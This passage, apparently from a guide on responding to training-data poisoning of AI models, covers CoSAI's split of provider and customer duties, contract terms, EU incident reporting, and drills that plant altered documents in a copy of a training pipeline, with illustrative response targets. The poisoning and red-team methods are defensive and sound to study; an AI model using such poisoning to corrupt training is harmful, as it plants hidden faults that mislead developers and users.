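CoSAI makes model providers responsible for a model's basic robustness, safety training and secure infrastructure. It makes customers responsible for their prompts, the filters in their applications, compliance and detecting incidents. This division is reasonable for prompt injection, which a customer can often see in its own logs. When a model is poisoned, a customer may be the only one to see the bad output but usually cannot inspect the training data behind it.

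Contracts should therefore require the provider to tell customers which model versions are suspect, what those versions might do and which version is safe to use. They should also require customers to keep the relevant inputs and outputs and give the provider examples it can reproduce. A company that builds a high-risk medical system on someone else's model may have its own reporting deadline under Article 73, and it can't judge whether the model caused an injury without the provider's information.

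### Exercises

CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which staff talk through a scenario, and practical drills that include data poisoning. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest at least one tabletop within 90 days of starting an AI response programme, but they recommend prompt injection as the scenario. Nelson and colleagues set no interval but encourage companies to include suppliers. The fictional developer could hold a tabletop every quarter, devote one a year to poisoning, and run a full technical drill before each major training run.

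A drill should produce measurements. These targets are illustrative:

| What to measure | How to test it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | Create an unexplained change to a test shard | 24 hours |
| Time to save the live state | Order a stop on a real test job | 15 minutes |
| Tracing | Ask for every run and derived model linked to the shard | All of them within four hours |
| Independence | Announce halfway through that the training lead is a suspect | The response continues without that person's access |
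| Reporting | Ask legal staff for an early warning based on incomplete facts | 24 hours |
| Restraint | Include an alert with an innocent cause | The team closes it without pausing a run |

The reporting test can use real forms. The European Commission has published a template for serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

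For the technical part, Banerjee and Aarne recommend attacking a copy of the training pipeline, because attacking a real run could corrupt it irreversibly. They would first give the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, then remove advantages in later rounds to find the minimum protection that stops the attack. They are unsure how to test poisoning in pre-training, since the effect has to survive all the later stages. The fictional developer could still test whether its staff find the altered documents, even if the drill ends before any model is trained on them.

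Small drills give imprecise results. If investigators find 14 of 20 planted documents, their measured success rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Finding 16 at the next drill would not show that they had improved. Planting 200 documents would give a much better estimate, provided the documents vary enough that one search can't find them all.
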